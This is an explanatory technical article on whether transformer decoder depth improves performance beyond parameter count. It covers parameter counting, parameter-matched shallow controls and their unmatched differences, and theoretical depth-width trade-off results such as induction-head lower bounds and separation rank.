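# Does Network Depth Help Beyond Parameter Count? Width-Matched Comparisons of Deep and Shallow Transformer Decoders

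## Depth, width and parameter count in a transformer decoder

A transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, with one stack to process the source sentence and a second, the decoder, to produce the translation. Language models such as GPT-3 use only a decoder, which takes the text so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token.

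Depth and width describe most of a transformer decoder's shape. Depth, written L, is the number of layers applied one after another. Width, written d, is the size of the vector that represents each token between layers. Increasing either one adds parameters, so it is hard to tell whether depth helps in any other way.

### What a layer does

The model first replaces each token with a vector of d numbers from a learned table, the embedding matrix. Each layer then updates every token's vector in two steps. Vaswani and colleagues used d = 512 and six layers.

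The first step is attention, which moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. A score is the dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by the square root of the key size. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the result for each token is the weighted sum of the values. A mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so a prediction can depend only on the text before it. A layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own smaller matrices. A fourth matrix, the output projection, combines their results.

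The second step is the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. One matrix expands the token's vector from d to d_ff numbers (the feed-forward width), a nonlinear function acts on each number, and another matrix shrinks the vector back to d.

Neither step replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and this addition is the residual connection. If h₀ is the token's embedding and δᵢ is the total change that layer i makes, then after s layers the vector is

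h = h₀ + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₛ.

In *Loopback Transformer*, Ouyang, Cai and colleagues (2026) write the ordinary transformer as a sum of layer updates to compare it with other schemes for combining them. The sum shows that whatever an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless a layer in between cancels it.

After the last layer, the output head multiplies the vector by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, and another softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Vaswani and colleagues used the same weights for the embedding matrix and the output head, while other models store the two separately.

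### Counting the weights

Take attention first. With h heads, each head's query matrix has d rows and d/h columns, so the h query matrices together hold d² weights. The keys need another d², the values another d², and the output projection d² more, which makes 4d². The feed-forward network has a d × d_ff matrix and a d_ff × d matrix. Hence

parameters per layer = 4d² + 2·d·d_ff.

*Introduction to Transformers* (2023) gives d_ff = 4d as a common choice. This makes the second term 8d², so the layer has 12d² weights, two thirds of them in the feed-forward network. A stack of L layers has 12·L·d² weights. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) defines model size as this quantity, and *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) derives the same count in the same way.

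The formula omits biases (constants added after a matrix multiplication) and the weights of the normalization steps that keep the vectors at a stable scale. Their number grows in proportion to d, so it is small next to the d² terms when d is large. *TwIST* (2025) gives a fuller GPT-2-style count in which they total 11d per layer, or about 0.12% of the layer's parameters at d = 768.

A change to the feed-forward network matters more. Many recent models use SwiGLU, a variant with a third matrix, which makes the count 4d² + 3·d·d_ff. For example, *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Index-1.9B, a small language model from the Chinese video company Bilibili with 36 layers, d = 2048 and d_ff = 5888. The SwiGLU formula gives 1.906 billion parameters, in line with the reported 1.9 billion non-embedding parameters.

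An embedding matrix for a vocabulary of V tokens holds V·d weights, and a separate output head holds V·d more. Neither depends on the number of layers. The table below uses the plain 12d² formula and the 50,257-token vocabulary of Kaplan and colleagues.

| Depth | Width | Parameters in the layers | Parameters in the embedding matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 768 | 42.5 million | 38.6 million |
| 12 | 768 | 84.9 million | 38.6 million |
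| 24 | 768 | 169.9 million | 38.6 million |
| 12 | 1536 | 339.7 million | 77.2 million |

Layer parameters grow linearly with depth L and with the square of width d. Embeddings make up a large share of the parameters here because the models are small. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) lists a 12-layer model of width 480 with 57.4 million parameters, of which 33.2 million are outside the embeddings. In a 30-layer model of width 1504, embeddings account for only 8% of the parameters.

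A parameter count can therefore be misleading if it doesn't specify whether embeddings are included. The 12-layer model in the table has exactly twice the layer parameters of the 6-layer model, but with embeddings included it is only about 1.5 times as large. When Kaplan and colleagues counted embeddings, their models' performance appeared to depend strongly on the number of layers as well as on size, but without embeddings, models of different depths followed a single trend, except those with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions.

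### Validation loss and benchmark accuracy

Training adjusts a model's weights to give the correct next token a higher probability. Validation loss measures how well this has worked on text held out from training, so it can be used to compare models. It is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats per token, and one that guessed uniformly among 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 3 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 20.

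Validation loss ranks models fairly consistently across collections of web text. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) trained 22 transformers of many shapes and computed their loss on 100 million held-out tokens, then on other collections of web text. The losses varied with the collection, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that a model gets right. For multiple-choice questions, a common procedure takes the option that the model finds most probable as its answer. Accuracy is closer than loss to what people want from a model, but it is a coarser measure, based on thousands of questions rather than millions of tokens. It is also sensitive to factors unrelated to architecture. Li and colleagues continued the training of one partly trained model in two runs, with the same depth, width and parameter count. The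 runs were identical except that one data mixture included 7% instruction data (questions or requests paired with answers). On MMLU, an exam-style knowledge test, the model scored 51.21 with instruction data and 43.75 without. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, it scored 57.80 with instruction data and 63.21 without.

Lower loss usually goes with higher accuracy, though loosely. McLeish and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts accuracy from the loss on the correct benchmark answers. The fit was noisy, and they suspect this was because their models varied in width and depth. If they are right, two models with different widths and depths could have the same loss but different benchmark accuracy.

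### The confound

If a 12-layer model beats a 6-layer model of the same width on either measure, the improvement may not come from depth itself. The 12-layer model also has twice the layer parameters, and larger models generally do better.

A larger parameter count alone can account for much of a deeper model's lower loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that, for models trained to near convergence on plentiful data, the loss falls in proportion to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of non-embedding parameters. Doubling N therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95. If the 6-layer model reaches 3.00 nats, their rule predicts about 2.85 for a model of twice the size, almost regardless of its shape. A 12-layer model of that size that reached 2.85 would not be evidence that depth itself helps. A loss of 2.80 might be, but the exponent comes from one dataset and one family of training recipes, so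 it would be rash to rest a claim about 0.05 nats on it.

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, describe the problem of separating the effect of depth from that of parameter count and design their experiments around it. According to *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025), existing theory cannot separate the gains from width and depth from the gains due to total parameter count. Researchers usually address this with a parameter-matched comparison, in which they widen the shallower model until it has as many parameters as the deeper one. The widened model is called the width-matched control because its width is adjusted, but the two models still differ in width and only their parameter counts are equal.

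### Why depth might matter in itself

Layers run in sequence, so layer 7 can use what layer 6 computed, and some computations require this. Attention heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot use one another's results.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear small example of what depth can add. It analyzes transformers with attention but no feed-forward networks. The one-layer models worked much like lookup tables, using the current token and some earlier token to raise the probability of a third. The two-layer models developed a better mechanism, called induction heads. Suppose the tokenizer splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text has reached "D" for the second time. A head in the first layer has added to each position's vector a record of the token just before it. A head in the second layer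 can then attend to the position whose record is "D", find "urs" there, and raise the probability of "urs" as the next token. The second head builds its keys from the first head's output, so this mechanism does not fit into a single layer, however wide. It works even on repeated strings of random tokens, where statistics about English can't help.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation that a model can perform without interpretable intermediate steps, such as written-out reasoning.

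### Why width might do instead

A second layer helps in this way only if it uses what the first layer produced. If it doesn't, Elhage and colleagues point out, the two-layer model is equivalent to a one-layer model with extra heads, which a wider single layer could also hold. In their small two-layer model, most heads took no substantial part in such composition, so much of the added depth acted as added width. (They later reported that a software bug had distorted their diagram of which heads compose, and posted a corrected one.) Kaplan and colleagues mention that a deep network may behave like an ensemble of shallower ones, as other researchers had suggested for image networks. In that case depth would hardly matter at fixed size.

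Width also limits how much information can pass between layers, because the same d numbers have to carry everything that earlier layers computed. With d_ff = 4d, halfway through a 50-layer model, the feed-forward units that have already contributed to this vector outnumber its entries by 100 to 1. Elhage and colleagues call the vector's dimensions "bandwidth" and expect demand for it to be high. At a fixed parameter count, a deeper model has more layers sharing a smaller vector, which is a disadvantage of adding depth.

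### Three questions about depth

"Does depth help?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ for the same models.

Someone with spare hardware may only want to know whether adding layers to an existing model will improve it. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 6-layer model of equal width is a good way to find out, because the extra parameters are part of the change they want to test.

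Testing whether depth itself helps requires comparing models with equal parameter counts. Li and colleagues trained two models with 1.01 billion non-embedding parameters each, one with 36 layers and one with 9 wider layers. The deeper model was consistently better. This is a single pair of runs, and they say they have not established at what depth the benefit stops.

The remaining question is whether more layers help at equal compute or equal time. The compute question is easier because compute is nearly proportional to parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that processing one token takes about 2N + 2·L·n·d operations, where n is the context length. At d = 768 and n = 1,024, the second term adds about 11% to the first, and it adds proportionally more in narrower models.

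Depth can increase training time even when parameter count is fixed. Layer k cannot start until layer k − 1 has finished, so processors cannot split up a stack of layers the way they split up one large matrix multiplication. Petty and colleagues timed training steps for models with 374 million parameters and found that time per step grew linearly with depth. In one set of runs by McLeish and colleagues, deeper models reached a given loss with fewer operations, but wider models reached it in fewer GPU hours. McLeish and colleagues think the GPU-hour advantage probably comes from how they split work across processors, so it may not carry over to other setups.

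Results for image models are similar. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared a 48-layer vision transformer with a shallower, wider one of roughly equal parameter count and operation count. The deep model was clearly better on those two measures, but the wide model was not necessarily worse on time per image.

Models with the same number of parameters can also need different amounts of memory during training. A model has to store the intermediate vectors of every layer, and Li and colleagues note that this storage grows with L·d, while parameters grow with L·d². By that rule, their 36-layer model needs about twice the activation memory of their 9-layer model with the same number of parameters.

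## Building a shallow model with the same parameter count

The 12-layer model with d = 768 and d_ff = 3,072 has 84.9 million parameters in its layers, and its 6-layer version has half as many. The width-matched control is a third model, with 6 layers and about 84.9 million layer parameters. The experiment trains all three models on the same text for the same number of tokens.

### How a gain splits

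Suppose the arms get the accuracies below on some benchmark. The scores are invented, and most experiments leave out the arm in the last row.

| Arm | Layers | d | Layer parameters | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 6 | 768 | 42.5 million | 40% |
| Shallow, widened (control) | 6 | 1,088 | 85.2 million | 46% |
| Deep | 12 | 768 | 84.9 million | 49% |
| Deep, narrowed | 12 | 544 | 42.6 million | 41% |

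The deep model beats the shallow one by 9 points. The control, which has as many parameters as the deep model but no more layers than the shallow one, gains 6 of those points, so size alone can account for them. In a matched comparison, the other 3 points count as the effect of depth.

Calling the remainder "depth" is imprecise, because the deep model has 6 more layers than the control and its vectors have 320 fewer dimensions. The extra layers might add 5 points while the lost width removes 2, or the layers might add 3 while the width has no effect. The comparison only gives the net result.

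The split also depends on which change comes first. Going from the shallow model to the control and then to the deep model increases size first and depth second, which gives depth a gain of 3 points. Going through the narrowed deep model reverses the order. Trading width for depth at the small size gains 1 point, and doubling the parameters at 12 layers then gains 8. Six extra layers are therefore worth 1 point at 42.5 million parameters and 3 points at 85 million. Real models may well behave like this, since Petty and colleagues found that the best depth rose with model size. Three arms measure the value of depth only at the larger size, so anyone relying on them should state that size.

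Another design widens a baseline in one arm and deepens it in another, without matching the parameters added. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) describes a 12-layer model with d = 768 that was widened to d = 1,152 in one arm and deepened to 18 layers in another. The deepened arm lowered validation loss more per added parameter. This is weaker evidence for depth than it looks, because extra parameters bring diminishing returns and the widened arm added more of them. Widening multiplied the layer parameters by 2.25, and deepening multiplied them by 1.5. Under the power law of Kaplan and colleagues, in which loss does not depend on shape, the loss would fall by 6.0% in the widened arm and 3.0% in the deepened one. The deepened arm would then look about 27% better per added parameter even if depth had no effect. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* includes a warning against taking the result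 as a general preference for depth.

### Two ways to widen the shallow model

The obvious way to match the deep model's size is to increase d and keep d_ff = 4d. Six layers then have 72d² weights. Setting this equal to the deep model's 84,934,656 gives d = 768·√2, or about 1,086. In general, halving the number of layers means multiplying the width by √2 to keep the same count. The width must also be divisible by the number of attention heads. With 64-dimensional heads, as in the deep model, the nearest choice is d = 1,088, which gives 17 heads and 85.2 million weights, 0.3% more than the deep model.

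The other way is to keep d and enlarge only d_ff. Petty and colleagues derived a formula for this. Let A be the number of parameters in a layer outside its feed-forward network, and let β be the number of feed-forward parameters per unit of d_ff, so that a layer holds A + β·d_ff. Start with n layers, add k layers (k is negative when removing them), and let w be the amount by which d_ff must shrink to keep the total constant:

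n·(A + β·d_ff) = (n + k)·(A + β·(d_ff − w)).

The embeddings would add the same amount to both sides, because d does not change, so they drop out. Dividing by β and solving for w gives

w = (1 − n/(n + k)) · (d_ff + A/β).

In the example, A = 4d² = 2,359,296 and β = 2d = 1,536, so A/β is also 1,536. Removing 6 of the 12 layers makes k = −6, and the first bracket becomes 1 − 12/6 = −1. Then w = −(3,072 + 1,536) = −4,608, so d_ff rises from 3,072 to 7,680. The six layers have 84,934,656 parameters.

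Anyone reusing the formula should check how many matrices the feed-forward network has. Petty and colleagues print β as 2d, which is correct for two matrices, but the models they list do not match that value. Their 12-layer model with d = 768 has d_ff = 2,048, and its 6-layer counterpart has d_ff = 5,121. With β = 2d, the 6-layer model would have d_ff = 5,632. A gated network with three matrices has β = 3d, which gives 5,120.

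Petty and colleagues varied d_ff to keep each layer's attention identical across depths. The total number of attention heads still changes with depth, so a 6-layer model has half as many as a 12-layer model. The method also limits how deep the model can be. In the example, a 24-layer model would have d_ff equal to d, and a 36-layer model would use its whole parameter budget on attention. Models in their experiments got worse once d_ff fell below d.

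The two controls can score differently, and then the remainder depends on which one the experimenter trained. Training more than one control guards against this. *Multi-Branch Transformer* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did so for a related question. It splits the middle of a transformer into parallel branches of layers, which makes the model shallower, and tests whether a plain shallow, wide transformer does as well. At the smallest size, the standard model had 12 layers with d = 1,024, and both controls had 9 layers. One control had all its layers widened to 1,280. The other kept the first three and last three at 1,024 and had only the middle three widened, to 1,664. The branched model beat both controls at all four model sizes, so its advantage doesn't depend on one poor choice of how to widen the control.

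### Counting the embeddings

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the embedding matrix and a separate output head add 2 × 32,000 × d weights. This is 49.2 million for the deep model, which brings its total to 134.1 million. The control with d = 1,088 matches the deep model in the layers but has 69.6 million weights in these two matrices, so its total is 154.9 million, about 15% more than the deep model's.

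To match on the total, solve

72d² + 64,000d = 134,086,656,

which gives d ≈ 991. The layers of this control hold only 70.7 million parameters, 17% fewer than the deep model's. A paper that reports a shallow model "with the same number of parameters" could therefore mean d = 1,088 or d = 991. The control with d_ff = 7,680 avoids the problem, because its embeddings are the same size as the deep model's and it matches on both counts.

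*Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) gives the total parameter count as 2vd + LKd², where v is the vocabulary size and K is 12 for a plain layer with d_ff = 4d. Its models change width from layer to layer, but their embeddings keep the baseline's width, so the embedding term cancels in that comparison too. The derivation rounds to whole numbers only at the end.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran comparisons under both counting rules in *DepthBench*, a set of language models of different shapes built to test ten designs for normalization and residual connections. In the main set, every model has about 400 million parameters in total, including an untied output head. The layers hold 284 million of these in the 16-layer model and 345 million in the 70-layer model, a 21% increase that arises because the deeper model's embeddings are narrower. A second set keeps the layers' combined parameter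 count near 300 million instead. There the total falls from 425 million at 16 layers to 354 million at 84 layers, which puts the deep models at a disadvantage on total size. For two of the ten designs, deep models won in both sets, so the embeddings can't be the reason they won.

### Head sizes and the 5% tolerance

Changing d rarely gives an exact parameter match, mainly because d must be a multiple of the attention head size. With 64-dimensional heads, d moves in steps of 64 and can miss its target by up to 32. Parameters grow with d², so the relative error in the parameter count is about twice the relative error in d, or up to 6% at d = 1,088 and up to 25% at d = 256.

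*Block-Based Double Decoders* (Alexander, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) compares three architectures at sizes from 6.25 million to 100 million parameters. Changing width alone did not bring its smallest models close enough to the target parameter count, so the paper also varies their number of layers. This is reasonable in a comparison of architectures, but in a test of depth it would change the variable under study.

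McLeish and colleagues had a coarser grid of widths, in multiples of 256, because their heads have 128 dimensions each and every model has an even number of heads. The 6-layer control in the example would be 11% too small with d = 1,024 or 39% too large with d = 1,280, while a 7-layer model with d = 1,024 would be less than 4% off. They accepted models within 5% of each target size, which allows a fair range of shapes. Wang and colleagues instead fixed the number of heads at 16 and changed the size of each head. This gives finer control over d, but head size then varies with depth, from 76 dimensions in their 16-layer model to 40 in their 70-layer one.

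If parameter counts are matched to within ±5%, two models can still differ in size by about 10%. By the Kaplan power law, that difference alone would give the larger model about 0.8% lower loss, or 0.02 nats at a loss of 3. Architecture papers often report gains not much bigger than this. Li and colleagues built two-branch models from layers of the standard width, and the best at each size improved on the standard transformer by 0.025 to 0.031 nats. A 10% size difference would have obscured most of that gain, but these models were only 1% to 1.5% larger than the standard ones in the parameters that each token uses.

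When the parameter counts can't be matched exactly, it helps to give the shallow control more parameters than the deep model, so that a larger parameter count can't explain a win for the deep model. The choice of 1,088 over 1,024 follows this rule.

### What the controls leave unmatched

Both 6-layer controls have as many layer parameters as the deep model but differ from it in most other respects. In the table, the wide control has d = 1,088 and the feed-forward control has d_ff = 7,680. The operation counts are for one forward pass with a context of 1,024 tokens, using the formula of Kaplan and colleagues.

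| | Deep | Wide control | Feed-forward control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| d | 768 | 1,088 | 768 |
| d_ff | 3,072 | 4,352 | 7,680 |
| Layer parameters | 84.9 million | 85.2 million | 84.9 million |
| Total with embeddings and head | 134.1 million | 154.9 million | 134.1 million |
| Attention heads in the stack | 144 | 102 | 72 |
| Attention weights | 28.3 million | 28.4 million | 14.2 million |
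| Feed-forward units in the stack | 36,864 | 26,112 | 46,080 |
| Operations per token in the layers | 189 million | 184 million | 179 million |
| L·d | 9,216 | 6,528 | 4,608 |

The wide control has as many attention weights as the deep model but 42 fewer heads, so it can form fewer separate attention patterns. The feed-forward control has half the heads and half the attention weights of the deep model. If the deep model beats the feed-forward control on a task that depends on looking up many earlier tokens, the cause may be its extra attention rather than its extra sequential steps.

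Excluding the output head, the deep model does about 3% more operations per token than the wide control. The gap comes from computing attention scores, which takes more operations as L·d and context length grow, and it reaches 10% at 4,096 tokens. The output head adds 64,000d operations per token, which brings the total to 238 million for the deep model and 253 million for the wide control.

Published formulas for training compute also differ. Alexander and colleagues estimate a layer's training compute as 72Td² + 12T²d for a context of T tokens. Wang and colleagues halve the T² term for causal models, because attention scores for later tokens are unnecessary. Two experimenters who match compute with different formulas can therefore end up with controls of different widths.

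**Memory.** When it generates text, a model stores the keys and values of every earlier token in every layer. This key-value cache grows with L·d, so the deep model's cache is 41% larger than the wide control's and twice as large as the feed-forward control's. At 400 million parameters, Wang and colleagues measured a cache more than twice as large for their 70-layer model as for their 16-layer one. The 70-layer model also needed about 4.4 trillion operations to read a 4,096-token prompt, compared with about 3.0 trillion for the 16-layer model.

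Training memory is harder to predict. Li and colleagues' report on Index-1.9B gives the rule that activations grow with L·d, which holds when d_ff grows in proportion to d. The rule doesn't hold for the feed-forward control. Its vectors between layers take half as much memory as the deep model's, but it has 25% more feed-forward units, whose outputs are also stored during training.

Layers run one after another, so a six-layer model takes half as many steps as a twelve-layer one, though each step does more work. Wang and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, GPU time and peak memory rose sharply toward the deepest. They measured only forward passes on one type of GPU, so the figures don't carry over directly to training time.

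The best learning rate can change with a model's shape, so a rate tuned on the deep model may put a shallow control at a disadvantage. McLeish and colleagues divide a base rate by d·√L. This happens to give the deep model and the wide control nearly the same rate, because their L·d² is nearly equal, but it gives the feed-forward control a rate 41% higher.

A more careful control can remove some of these differences, but never all of them. If d_ff is always 4d, the layers' parameter count is proportional to L·d² and the cache size to L·d, so two models that match on both must have the same d and therefore the same L.

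Letting d_ff vary gives more ways to match the two models. A 6-layer model with d = 1,536 and d_ff = 1,536 exactly matches the deep model in layer parameters, layer operations and cache size. But it has twice the attention weights and twice the embeddings, and its feed-forward network no longer expands the vector. Few people would build such a model except for this comparison, and it would be a weak baseline for the deep model to beat.

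### Other matching rules

No control matches everything, so the experimenter has to choose which quantity to hold equal, and the choice changes the control a good deal. The table gives the width of the 6-layer control under several matching rules, with d_ff = 4d, a 1,024-token context and the 32,000-token vocabulary.

| Quantity held equal | d of the control | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the layers | 1,086 | Is the same stock of layer weights worth more as 12 layers or as 6? |
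| All parameters | 991 | Which shape is better when the stored model has a size limit? |
| Operations in the layers | 1,103 | Which shape makes better use of the same computation in the layers? |
| All operations, with the output head | 1,047 | Which shape is better for a fixed compute budget? |
| Key-value cache | 1,536 | Which shape is better when memory for long contexts is the limit? |
| Time per token | depends on the hardware | Which shape is better at a required speed? |

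The control that matches on cache size has twice as many layer parameters as the deep model. It would probably outperform the deep model, which would be useful to someone who serves long documents from a small GPU, but that result would not show whether depth helps at a fixed parameter count.

Matching on compute makes most sense when parameter count is a poor guide to compute. Li and colleagues used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer holds 64 small feed-forward networks and sends each token through 8 of them. Their smallest standard model has 0.80 billion parameters, of which 139 million are active in its layers for any one token. Two such models could have the same number of parameters but need very different amounts of training compute, so Li and colleagues adjusted the widths of their controls until training compute was within 2% of the standard model's. In a separate test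 of how branches should store keys and values, they matched the cache size exactly, which required new head counts.

Generation time is the hardest quantity to match because it depends on how people use the model. The same group splits the time to generate a token into a fixed time for each sequential layer and the time spent reading data from memory. With one short request, the fixed time dominates and fewer layers help most. With long inputs and many requests at once, cache size matters more. A control tuned to match the deep model's speed in one setting can be faster or slower than it in another.

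Researchers can also match models on an outcome. Petty and colleagues tested whether deeper models generalize better only because they are better language models. They took a checkpoint of each deeper model from when its perplexity matched a shallow model's final perplexity, then fine-tuned those checkpoints on the test tasks. This separates a task-specific benefit of depth from better language modeling overall, but a deeper model that learns faster reaches the matching perplexity after seeing less text, so the amount of training is no longer equal.

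In *Wide Attention Is the Way Forward for Transformers?*, Brown, Zhao and colleagues (2022) kept the total number of attention heads equal, so their widest models were on average 71% of the size of their deepest ones.

### What a win, a tie or a loss would mean

If the deep model beats the wide control, size alone does not explain its lead over the small shallow model. The result would show that 12 layers of width 768 do better than 6 layers of width 1,088 at this size and with this training recipe. Parameter count probably wouldn't explain the difference, because the control has 15% more parameters in total. The result would be weaker evidence that sequential computation is the reason, because the deep model also has more heads and performs slightly more operations in its layers, and a badly chosen learning rate could have held the control back. Beating the feed-forward control as well,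 or a control matched on operations, would rule out some of these explanations.

If the deep model ties with a shallow model of the same parameter count, extra parameters can account for its whole lead over the small shallow model. The extra layers may still help, with their benefit canceled by the harm from narrower vectors. A test with too few questions can also produce a tie when there is a real gap. A genuine tie favors deploying the shallow model, which needs a smaller cache and runs fewer steps in sequence.

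If the deep model does worse than the 6-layer model, width was the better use of the parameters here. The deep model may be too narrow at this size, or the rest of the design may not suit a deep stack. Wang and colleagues found that the same trade of width for depth raised the loss with standard residual connections and lowered it with two newer designs. The result also wouldn't show that 6 layers is the best depth, since an 8-layer model of the same size, with d near 941, might beat both.

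## What theorems say about trading depth for width

A proof can cover every network of a given depth and width, while an experiment with matched models covers only the few that were trained. A proof can therefore show that no 6-layer model below some width computes a certain function, which failed training runs cannot establish. However, proofs need simplifying assumptions, and many are informative only for very long inputs. The number of parameters needed to replace depth with width matters as much as whether the replacement is possible, because the result means little if the wider model needs a trillion parameters.

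### Induction in one layer or two

The induction heads described earlier predict whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current token. They need two layers because the second head searches records that the first one wrote. A single layer can also do the task if it is large enough, and *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) works out how large it must be.

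Suppose the task is to read a sequence that ends in "?", find the one earlier "?", and output the 0 or 1 right after it. In the first layer, the key at each position depends only on that position and its token. A 1 that follows "?" therefore has the same key as a 1 in the same position that follows another token, so the head at the last token can't pick it out. The layer can only carry information about all the candidates, along with the location of the earlier "?", to the last position and choose among them there.

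The proof relies on a communication problem. Suppose Alice holds a list of k bits and Bob holds a number i. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name bit i. Alice doesn't know i, so the message needs at least k bits. Sanford and colleagues build a sequence by putting a marker before each of Alice's bits, and they make the marker before bit i a "?". If a one-layer transformer could solve induction on this sequence, Alice would only need to send Bob the weighted average of the values at the bit positions and the sum of their weights for each head. The size of this message is proportional to heads × width × precision, where precision is the number of bits per stored number. That product must therefore grow at least in proportion to the sequence length n.

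Two layers can do this with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and about log n bits of precision. Width can therefore replace the second layer, but the width needed grows with the length of the text. Widening only the feed-forward layers can't replace it, because the proof holds even if the model can apply any function after attention. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a similar one-layer limit for recognizing correctly nested brackets.

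The bound is weak at ordinary sizes. For a layer with 12 heads, d = 768 and 16-bit numbers, the product is about 147,000, so the theorem does not rule out a one-layer solution for a 1,024-token context. Even if a one-layer solution exists, training may fail to find it. Sanford and colleagues cite an experiment by Bietti and colleagues in which one-layer models were hard to train on induction, while two-layer models learned it.

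A harder version of the task matches the last k tokens instead of only the last one. An earlier construction used three layers with one head each, for any k, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces this to two layers. The layer count of a known construction, including those below, is only an upper limit on the number of layers a task needs.

### Separation rank and the depth threshold

*The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020) compares depth and width in general instead of on one task, using a measure called separation rank. The input positions are split into two equal halves, A and B, and the network's output is written as a sum of products, each with one factor that depends only on A and one that depends only on B. The separation rank is the smallest number of products needed. A function of rank 1 can't take account of whether the two halves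 fit together. For comparison, (a − b)², which is zero only when a and b agree, expands to a² − 2ab + b² and has rank 3.

The proof covers a simplified transformer without the softmax, the normalization or the nonlinearity in the feed-forward network. Each layer then multiplies together a query, a key and a value, all computed from the same input, so every layer triples the degree of the polynomial that the network computes. The degree is 3^L after L layers, which is why the threshold, L = log₃ d, uses a base-3 logarithm. For d = 768, the threshold is 6.05.

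With H heads per layer, the bounds are as follows.

| Regime | Lower bound on log₃(rank) | Upper bound on log₃(rank) |
|---|---|---|
| L < log₃ d | 3^(L−2) · (log₃(d − H) + 1.37 − L) | ½ · (3^L − 1) · log₃(d + H) |
| L > log₃ d | about ½ · d · L | about 2 · d · L |

Below the threshold, adding a layer roughly triples the logarithm of the rank, while doubling the width barely changes it, since width enters only through log₃ d. A shallower network therefore needs far more width to match a deeper one. The conference version of the paper, *Limits to Depth Efficiencies of Self-Attention* by Levine, Wies and colleagues, gives the example of a 6-layer network with d = 1,000. A 3-layer network needs a width of about 200,000 to match it, and a 2-layer network about 2 × 10¹⁷. (The inequality as printed gives smaller widths, about 76,000 and 7 × 10¹⁵.) By the parameter formula given earlier, the 3-layer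 network with a width of 200,000 would have 1.4 trillion weights, compared with 72 million for the 6-layer network.

Above the threshold, the width is too small to accommodate the extra combinations that new layers could form. The bounds then depend on the product of depth and width, so doubling either one has about the same effect. At a fixed parameter count, though, d·L is still 41% larger for a model with twice the layers. The bounds are too loose to confirm an advantage of that size, because the upper one is about four times the lower one, and Levine and colleagues state that they do not separate wide networks from deep ones in this regime. They do prove that a shallower network of polynomially larger width has a higher separation rank, but they only conjecture that it could reproduce the deeper network exactly.

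These results hold for all weight settings except a set of measure zero, so they describe networks with randomly drawn weights. A high separation rank means that a network can represent complicated dependencies between two parts of a text, but not necessarily the ones found in language.

Levine and colleagues therefore also trained ordinary transformers, with everything they had removed put back, at 6 to 48 layers and about 1 million to 600 million parameters. For each pair of neighboring depths they looked for the width at which the shallower model began to lose to a deeper one of equal size. That width did grow exponentially with depth, as the theory predicts, and the line

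ln d = 5.039 + 0.0555 · L

fits it closely (R² = 0.998). The rate is nowhere near the theoretical one. Each extra layer multiplies the crossing width by 1.057 instead of 3. For L = 12 the fit gives a width of about 300, while 3¹² is 531,441. At d = 768 the fit puts the transition at about 29 layers and the theorem puts it at 6. The theory got the form of the relation right and the numbers badly wrong, so the fit is the better guide for anyone choosing a shape.

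On that fit, a 6-layer model is too shallow once its width passes about 215. The 6-layer control with d = 1,088 should therefore perform worse than the 12-layer model with d = 768. The projected best shape at that size is 23 layers with d = 555. In the runs, deeper models did worse than shallow ones of the same size when both were small, which the bounds had not predicted. Levine and colleagues concluded that GPT-3, with 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, was too deep and should have had about 80 layers, but this is a long extrapolation from models of at most 48 layers.

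### How a small vocabulary caps width

*Which Transformer architecture fits my data?* (Wies, Levine and colleagues, 2021) adds a limit that depends on the input. The rank r of the embedding matrix, meaning the number of independent directions that the token vectors span, can't exceed d or the vocabulary size V. For the same simplified transformer, the logarithm of the separation rank grows at most in proportion to L · min(r, d), up to logarithmic factors. If r is 500, widening the network from 500 to 1,000 doesn't raise this bound, but adding layers does. The matching lower bound requires more than log₃ d layers, fewer heads than r and, for vocabulary embeddings, an input length that tends to infinity.

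The prediction held in trained models. Wies and colleagues compared 24 layers with 48 at equal sizes, using vocabularies of 257, 500 and 2,000 tokens on the same text. The deeper model began to outperform the shallower one when the shallower model's width was near the vocabulary size, so this happened at smaller model sizes when the vocabulary was smaller. A smaller vocabulary also means that each input covers less text, which could have caused the difference. To control for this, they kept the 2,000-token vocabulary and restricted the embedding matrix to rank 500. The deeper model then began to outperform the shallower one at a width of 504.

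This limit does not affect ordinary language models, since a 32,000-token vocabulary is much larger than the width of a control with d = 1,088. But many synthetic tasks use only a few dozen symbols, so a widened shallow model may be unable to use its extra width. A deep model could then outperform it partly because the vocabulary is small, even if the task needs no long chain of steps.

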